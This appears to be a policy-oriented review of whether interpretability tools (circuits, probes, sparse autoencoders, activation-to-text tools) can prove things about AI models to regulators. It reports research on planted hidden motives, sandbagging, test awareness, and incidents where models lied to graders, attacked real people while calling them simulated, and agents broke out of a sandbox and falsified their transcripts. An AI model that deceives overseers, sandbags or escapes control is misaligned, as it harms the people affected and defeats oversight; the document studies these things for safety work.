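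One possible remedy is to require all analysts to use the same setting. The table shows how much they still disagree when they must all make one choice the same way but can make the others freely.

| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate if everyone chooses the same |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed signal | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
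| Threshold for keeping connections | 3 | 70.7% |
| Way of corrupting the prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Fixing any single choice would not come close to solving the problem, and a standards body could easily fix the wrong one. The combination of replacement value and corruption accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size, and the metric accounted for only 0.7 per cent. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the statements the most.

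### How much of the disagreement is about size

When Mahale removed size from the statement and left only the layers, the flip rate fell to 57.3 per cent. Comparing only circuits with the same number of connections lowered it further, to 27.1 per cent. This reduction is much larger than any in the table and suggests that a standard should specify what size of circuit analysts should report.

However, the 27 per cent is an average over very different circuits. The 2,692 largest circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and those of equal size always gave the same statement. That is weak evidence of agreement, because random selections of 1,000 or more connections, which touch every component in the model, also gave just one statement. Among circuits with fewer than 5,000 connections, the study's figures imply that about 45 per cent of same-size pairs give different statements.

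About a third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections. Circuits of that size got the task right only about half the time, so a careful analyst would probably have rejected them. Judging by the counts, one of the two leading statements comes mostly from the largest circuits, which include close to a third of the model's connections, and the other comes mostly from the smallest, which hardly do the task.

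For this reason, two careful analysts would probably disagree less than 73 per cent of the time. The study also gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real analysts tend to use a few popular ones. However, Mahale points out that the software lacked at least one defensible way of replacing signals, so the study did not test every reasonable choice.

The discarded specifications add to the uncertainty. The size rule removed 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used the "comprehensiveness" metric, but 78 per cent of those that used "sufficiency". As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for just over half of the statements instead of the planned quarter.

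Mahale also created the program that turned circuits into statements, and no regulator has adopted it. Changing its size categories moved the flip rate only between 70 and 77 per cent, so the choice of categories matters little. A more serious objection is that the statements describe where a behaviour happens, while "general logic" more naturally means how it happens. All these circuits might support the sentence "the model picks the name that appears only once", but the study didn't test statements of that kind.

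In Mahale's comparison at equal size, circuits gave different statements in 27.5 per cent of pairs, and random selections of connections did so in 42.3 per cent. Circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but not enough for a filing that a second analyst should be able to reproduce.

### Evidence from larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and results on larger models might be more or less stable. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family, but had not run it at publication. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the whole design on a large model, though other researchers have tested parts of it.

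Several of these studies found that circuits were unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, across three tasks and three model architectures, small changes in the data or the analysis often produced substantially different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) includes experiments on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from the same set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. A modified discovery method made the circuits more stable without making them less faithful. But different sentence templates for one task still activated distinct circuits, so the researchers recommend analyzing each template separately.

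The best evidence for stability comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models represent whether something is alive. The researchers repeated their search with three random samples of prompts in GPT-2 and in three newer models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The circuits from different samples overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent. This is consistent with Mahale's result, since the researchers kept the method fixed and Mahale also found that the random sample hardly mattered. It suggests that analysts who follow the same fully specified method can sometimes reproduce each other's circuits, even in a larger model.

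A provider would also like its analysis to still hold after further training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Makou and colleagues cite it as evidence that the circuits for the name task are consistent across model sizes. This finding is encouraging but covers only that task.

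Some researchers accept that choices affect the result and try to account for them in the method. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes running the analysis under many configurations and recording how often each connection appears. Connections that always appear form the core, and the rest are contingent or noise. This method fits Mahale's approach well, because an authority could see how much of a filed circuit depends on the analyst. Its tests covered only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a mathematical guarantee that the circuit will stay the same if the dataset changes by no more than a set amount.

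Another option is to remove one of the choices, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Patching* by working without corrupted prompts. They compute gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions the gradients share, on the theory that these reflect the task and the rest reflects the wording. In GPT-2 small, the ten attention heads that ranked highest for the name task all belonged to the circuit earlier researchers had identified by hand. This is a good result, but it depends on taking the earlier circuit as the correct answer, and there may be more than one.

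### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched for alternatives with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, with only 96 in common. Each gave the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. In further searches they found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three.

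Their theoretical explanation is that the number of possible circuits grows extremely fast as a model gets deeper and wider, so a small circuit that can perform the task is unlikely to be the only one. In their view, a discovered circuit is a real mechanism but only one of many.

It is less clear whether the intact model uses all these circuits. When the researchers deleted only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though this removed just 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either those 96 connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is disabled. A search for any subnetwork that can do a task may find some that the model doesn't normally use.

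Newer models show a milder version of the same effect. The AI company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a model with 32 billion parameters changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using questions that require two steps of reasoning. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, and seven and eight in the other two.

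In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together could change the answer, two groups of them with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was fairly unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions. If it holds, circuit explanations may be closer to unique when a model is more confident in its answer.

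Different circuits may also be different descriptions of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small models to follow two distinct rules, which the tests distinguished.

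If the same is true of the name task, Mahale's flip rate may count differences that don't matter. Mahale answers this objection by checking whether the circuits succeed on the same sentences, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 even among the circuits that were right 95 per cent of the time, so the circuits were not interchangeable. The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues changed only the words, whereas Mahale also changed the discovery method.

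Because more than one circuit can perform the same behaviour, a provider can truthfully file one with a regulator without having found the others. If the provider then disables that circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour, another may still produce it, so the provider would have to test for the behaviour again.

### Two accounts of one small network

Analysts who study the same kind of network in great detail can still disagree about what they have found. The two peer-reviewed studies that Lan and colleagues cite examine a network with one hidden layer that learns to combine reorderings. Given two ways of reordering five objects, the network outputs the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so the network has only 14,400 possible inputs, and a researcher can test every one.

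The first study, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons sort reorderings into families, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place. Each neuron helps rule out one family, and together the neurons leave only the right answer.

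Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers, and argued that most of the first study's evidence fitted their own account equally well. Almost every neuron responded in the pattern they described, and in 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. Several kinds of intervention on the networks also produced the results they had predicted.

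The third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The matrices and the families were two aspects of one geometric structure. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the account based on families could not be true, so passing those tests was only weak evidence for that account.

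Shared settings would not have prevented this disagreement. The two teams used the same network design and the same task, and both found real patterns but interpreted them differently. The study that reconciled their findings came about 20 months after the first.

Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test that turns an explanation into a mathematical proof about the network. If the explanation is good enough, a program can use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy in less time than trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time. The explanation based on families guaranteed no minimum accuracy for any of them. But Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of these networks, even though the networks have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely.

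## Searching large language models for hidden faults before release

Tracing a circuit starts from a behaviour the analyst already knows, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence. A company about to release a language model also wants to find faults that nobody has noticed, such as a trigger that makes the model write insecure code. It can look for these with probes, sparse autoencoders, or newer tools that translate activations into ordinary text. To test these tools, researchers have planted faults in models and asked others to look for them.

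### Probes

A probe answers one question about a model's activations, for example whether the model is being deceptive. The analyst collects some honest and some deceptive answers, runs the model on all of them, and saves the activations from one layer. Each set of activations, h, is a list of thousands of numbers. Training then finds a weight for each number (together, w) and a constant b, so that the probe's output

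p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for the deceptive answers and close to 0 for the honest ones. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5 and p would be 0.82. The analyst can then run the probe on new conversations and read the ones that score highest.

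To test whether the model uses the information that the probe detects, the analyst can change the activations while the model is answering, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + αw

If the model deceives more when α is positive and less when it is negative, the direction w probably affects its behaviour. A large α can garble the model's output, so a careful analyst compares the effect with that of a random direction of the same size.

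The main danger is that a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the deceptive answers are longer, it may detect length instead of deception. A probe also can't find a fault that nobody thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to list the concepts in a model's activations without anyone specifying them in advance. It is intended to overcome superposition, in which, as Amodei explains, a network mixes concepts across its neurons and can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons.

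The autoencoder takes in the activations h and converts them into a much longer list, f, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts A, a, D and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value gives a shorter list of active components, called features, but a less accurate reconstruction. In practice, researchers also limit the size of the entries in D, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every fᵢ without making the list any shorter. To label a feature, somebody reads the passages that activate it most strongly. An AI system often does this now because there are millions of features.

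Researchers check a feature's label by raising or lowering the feature's activation and watching what the model does. When Anthropic raised the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature influences the output, but its label may still be incomplete. A feature labelled "deception" might also respond to novels about liars. A search can also miss a fault if the autoencoder has no feature for it. Even Anthropic's 30 million features probably covered only a small part of one model's concepts.

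In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported discouraging results from a test of sparse autoencoders. The team trained ordinary probes to recognise harmful user requests from raw activations, and compared them with classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from the training data, where the feature-based classifiers did noticeably worse. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

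The test did not settle whether autoencoders help find unknown faults, because harmful requests are a known target, for which a probe is the natural tool. But it contributed to a wider change in the team's research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear directly on safety, with experiments to measure progress. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail.

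### Translating activations into text

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces the long list of features with a few paragraphs of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one set of activations and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. If z is the description, training minimises the average of

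‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average set of activations. A tool that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Training from scratch was unstable, and some early experiments ended in garbled text. The researchers therefore first asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize text passages while imagining what a language model would be processing at that point. Training both copies on these summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

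The training objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, so checking them matters more than it did for the older tools. One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the tool's description suggested that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and used the difference to steer the model. "Rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

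In a stronger test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) offered a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model by the difference, and it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the model could not simply have been repeating an inserted word.

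The tool also produces false claims. For example, it might describe a text about a Korean dynasty as mentioning a king who does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, which can be checked against that text. There is no comparable way to check a claim such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader". The verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer something that the activations do not contain.

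It may also miss things that a model cannot describe. The researchers mention that a model with an implanted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other internal methods can detect it. This is a serious gap for a regulator worried about sabotage triggered by a certain date.

The amount of computation required also limits the tool's use. After the preparatory stage, training it for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each set of activations, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For these transcripts, an analyst must choose which parts to examine and may choose the wrong ones.

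Other tools in this family have different weaknesses. An "activation oracle" answers questions about activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its scores changed by up to 10 per cent when they reworded a question. The Jacobian lens uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts at a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy gradients and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, and the version is too new to have appeared on any list of approved tools written in early 2026.

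### A planted motive and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of such a search, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had given a hidden motive. When a company trains a chatbot, a second model, called a reward model, often scores its answers. The researchers trained Haiku on fake documents they had written about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 mistakes reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so.

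Four teams who knew nothing about this tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the motive. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Amodei writes that several teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, stresses instead that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

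The design can't fully separate these explanations, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. Later work favours the second explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents repeated the search. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fake documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not. The autoencoder may have helped largely by making the incriminating documents easier to find. Real faults may not have a document that explains them, and outside evaluators often won't see the training data.

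Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then reran the game with an AI agent as the auditor and tools trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with the text-translation tool but no training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

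This was the first time a tool had revealed the motive with any regularity from the activations alone, but most attempts still failed. At a success rate of 12 per cent, 20 attempts on this model would find the motive at least once about 92 per cent of the time. The company would then have 20 reports, most of them wrong, and would need some way to tell which were right.

The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers trained the tool on, a choice that written rules are unlikely to anticipate. The tool mentioned reward models when they trained it on a layer just before the middle, but not when they used one two-thirds of the way through. They knew to use the earlier layer because previous work on the same model had found the relevant feature there.

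### More models and harder faults

Testing only one planted motive gives a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in four ways each to make 56 faulty models. They trained some models on examples of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then used one of two methods to teach each model not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

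| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of the chat | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
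| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where the success rate rose from 40.2 per cent to an average of 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group of models. Tools that helped with easier targets often made the agent do worse on harder ones.

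Part of the problem was the agent. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might get more out of the internal tools. But the benchmark also makes every method look better than it would if some models had no fault, because all 56 have one and an agent is therefore never penalized for a false alarm.

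*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The aim was to detect whether a model "sandbags", or deliberately underperforms in tests, which could hide a dangerous capability. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some models harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, to confuse the search.

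After 160 hours of work, the searching team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. The team relied too much on transcripts, in which harmless quirks looked suspicious. Its deception probes had done better, correctly flagging one sandbagger across many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not know which readings to trust.

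In a second round, the searchers could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging as well, so the team still classified only two of five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This may be more useful to a regulator assessing a model's capabilities than knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password lock may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

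Every fault in these experiments came from deliberate training, and accidental faults could be easier or harder to detect, so the results do not show how often the tools would find a real fault. None of the experiments supports treating an internal search as a reliable test for release.

### What companies have done before release

The main public accounts of pre-release practice are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was the company's first to include tests based on interpretability. The model's output had often included remarks that a scenario looked like a test, so the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Misbehaviour then became more common in some scenarios. Anthropic still judged the model its best-behaved so far and released it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic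 Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the work as an influence on the team's change of direction.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used text translation to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The resulting descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

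In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. Attribution graphs, a form of circuit tracing built on sparse autoencoder features, pointed to the same explanation. The researchers interpreted a reference to deception at the final answer as a sign that the model had detected the mismatch, though another analyst might have taken it as a sign that the model had planned to deceive.

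The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found something more worrying. During training, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. According to the descriptions, the model treated this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. None of this appeared in its written reasoning.

Other developers have published less interpretability analysis of this kind. OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that it assessed deception partly by reading the model's written reasoning. Google reported in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 that it tested whether the model could act stealthily or work out its own situation. Neither method examines the model's activations.

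Anthropic's findings helped it diagnose faults, and the language switching pointed to training data that it could repair. But none of these accounts describes a finding from a model's internals that delayed or stopped a release. Anthropic may have found nothing serious enough, or it may not have trusted the tools enough to act on their results alone. The audits therefore give regulators little guidance on what to treat as a failing result.

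### When a model recognises a test

The most developed use of these tools before release is checking whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its reasoning contained no suggestion that the situation might be artificial. However, the text description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

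Nobody can directly observe what a model takes its situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the tool's readings changed as expected when the situation changed. They took activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the tool's descriptions of those activations presented the situation as a test. Readings were higher for tests than for real use. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating the situation as a test and fell when the researchers steered it away. Rewriting test questions to sound more like ordinary requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged.

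One test checked whether the model would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. The tool counted 16 per cent of transcripts from this test as showing awareness of being tested, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how often the model believes it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the tool detected less awareness than the model had stated in writing, apparently because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

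Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools and a judge that scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the interpretability readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

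In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a still higher figure from AISI's own testing. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider this possibility without it affecting the model's choices.

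A regulator would mainly want to know whether this awareness changes behaviour. If a model recognises every test but acts the same way in real use, the test results are still accurate. cheema criticises Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests estimating it by running the same tests with and without steering and reporting both results. Steering has side effects of its own, so the difference between the results would be only an estimate.

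A model's awareness of testing can also make bad behaviour look harmless. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a provider could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test.

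### From the 2027 goal to nearer aims

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His "MRI for AI" was meant to reveal problems including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. His prediction was more cautious than the company's target, as he bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years.

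By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been more tractable. Anthropic now uses tools that do this to monitor models in use, but he says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company could still improve them during 2027, the target year, but the 12 to 15 per cent success rate in the auditing game is far from reliable detection of most problems.

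Lindsey also attributes the change to greater demand. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was computing when it did so. Reading what the model writes is becoming less informative, and he cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

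### Nanda's argument and the replies

A common argument for interpretability is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could fake good behaviour in any test, but faking its activations would be much harder. Nanda used to accept this argument, but in 2025 he explained why he no longer did. He thinks interpretability cannot meet the standard that the argument sets for behavioural tests either. Networks mix concepts together, every current tool leaves some error, and no one could plausibly be very confident about a complicated property of a complicated system in unpredictable conditions.

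Nanda concludes that neither approach is likely to give highly reliable protection against AI far more capable than people, meaning something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". He still wants companies to use it alongside other methods, because tools that fail for different reasons catch more together than alone. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with him, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

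Some researchers object that the field is giving up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers must beat simpler methods on practical measures, work will survive because it scores well rather than because it produces understanding. Its example is translating activations into text, where nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. This is a good argument for funding long-term research, but it gives legislators no reason to require companies to use methods that don't yet exist.

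Nanda allows for one large exception, which is that many AI systems doing research might find methods that people would not. He says he cannot predict what they would achieve.

It has become less certain that reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to make progress than studying its internals, as Nanda thought in 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of those it assessed. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or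 interpretability.

OpenAI's own account somewhat weakens this example, because the company says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Henry also concedes that existing internal tools struggle with large models that work for a long time in complicated environments, as in this incident. The incident shows that written reasoning can be tampered with, but not that reading the activations would have worked better.

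## What the methods can and cannot prove to a regulator

The table lists five questions a regulator might ask and the best method now available for answering each. The third column gives invented examples of the most an honest provider could claim.

| Question | Best available method | Strongest honest statement | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse this person? | A counterfactual, checked by running the model again | "With 1,000 euros less debt and nothing else changed, the model would have accepted you." | Whether debt was the main reason, and whether it was a fair one |
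| What is the system's general logic? | Credit model: a readable model, or curves showing how the score responds to each input. Language model: no general method | "For last year's applicants, more debt never lowered the estimated risk." | How inputs combine; for a language model, almost everything |
| Does it rely on a protected characteristic? | Comparing refusal rates between groups, then changing suspected inputs | "Giving every applicant the same postcode halves the gap in refusal rates." | Where the rest of the gap comes from, and whether it is lawful |
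| Does it contain a hidden fault? | Several searches together: automated questioning, training data, probes, text translation | "The year 2024 makes the model write insecure code", or "We found nine of ten faults planted in similar models, and none in this one." | Whether it has faults unlike the planted ones |
| Does it lack a dangerous tendency? | Behavioural tests, repeated while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test | "In 3,000 simulated tasks, the model never did this." | What it does in other situations |

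### Questions about a credit model

A counterfactual is the best answer for a refused applicant because it is easy to check. Which counterfactual is best depends on what she wants to do with it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old who would have got the loan at 50 or younger. She can't become younger, so a bank that reports only changes an applicant can make might tell her to cancel a credit card. But to challenge the refusal as discrimination, she would need to know that her age affected it. A rule could therefore require the bank to report at least one change she could make that would have reversed the decision, plus any change to her age or another protected characteristic that would have done so.

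An analyst can show a credit model's general logic with a partial dependence plot. To plot the effect of debt, the analyst sets every past applicant's debt to zero and averages the model's scores, then does the same with debt at 1,000 euros, and so on. Averaging can hide opposite effects. If more debt raises the estimated risk for tenants and lowers it equally for homeowners, and the two groups are the same size, the line is flat. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

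Sovrano and colleagues score partial dependence plots at 0.70 for Annex IV, slightly below SHAP's 0.76. A regulator can reproduce the plots without choosing a baseline, but some of the altered applications will describe people who could hardly exist. The plots also show little about how inputs act in combination. A model with 40 inputs needs 40 curves, one for each input, but it has 780 pairs of inputs and 9,880 groups of three.

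A bank checking whether its model relies on a protected characteristic should start with behavioural evaluation, because a gap in refusal rates matters whatever causes it. The bank can then change suspected inputs to find where the gap comes from. If the model refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 20 per cent from another, and giving everyone the same postcode reduces the gap to five points, postcode accounts for about half of it. The rest may reflect real differences in income, or other stand-ins for ethnicity that nobody has thought of. Measuring the gap also requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the bank may not hold.

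Checking which inputs a model receives is much easier than proving that it doesn't use them improperly, so legal limits on inputs can sometimes make compliance easier to prove. Górski warns that data from social networks can bring race or gender into a credit score unnoticed, and points out that the Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant information about a consumer's finances.

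That shortcut doesn't work for a language model that reads CVs, because a name, a school and a sport can all hint at the applicant's sex. Barez and colleagues describe an automated agent that trains a probe for gender, turns the probe into a steering direction, and tests whether pushing the activations along that direction changes the output. A change would be evidence that the model uses the information. A probe alone can't provide that evidence. If the output doesn't change, the model may still represent gender in some other way.

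### Questions about a language model

Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark of 56 models with planted faults shows why a search for hidden faults needs several methods. One automated auditing program did worse overall than ordinary chat, but it was better at finding models that deferred too much to users, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for chat. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the program succeeded in 37 runs and chat in 60. A regulator who had approved only chat, because of its better average, would have missed many faults that the program could find.

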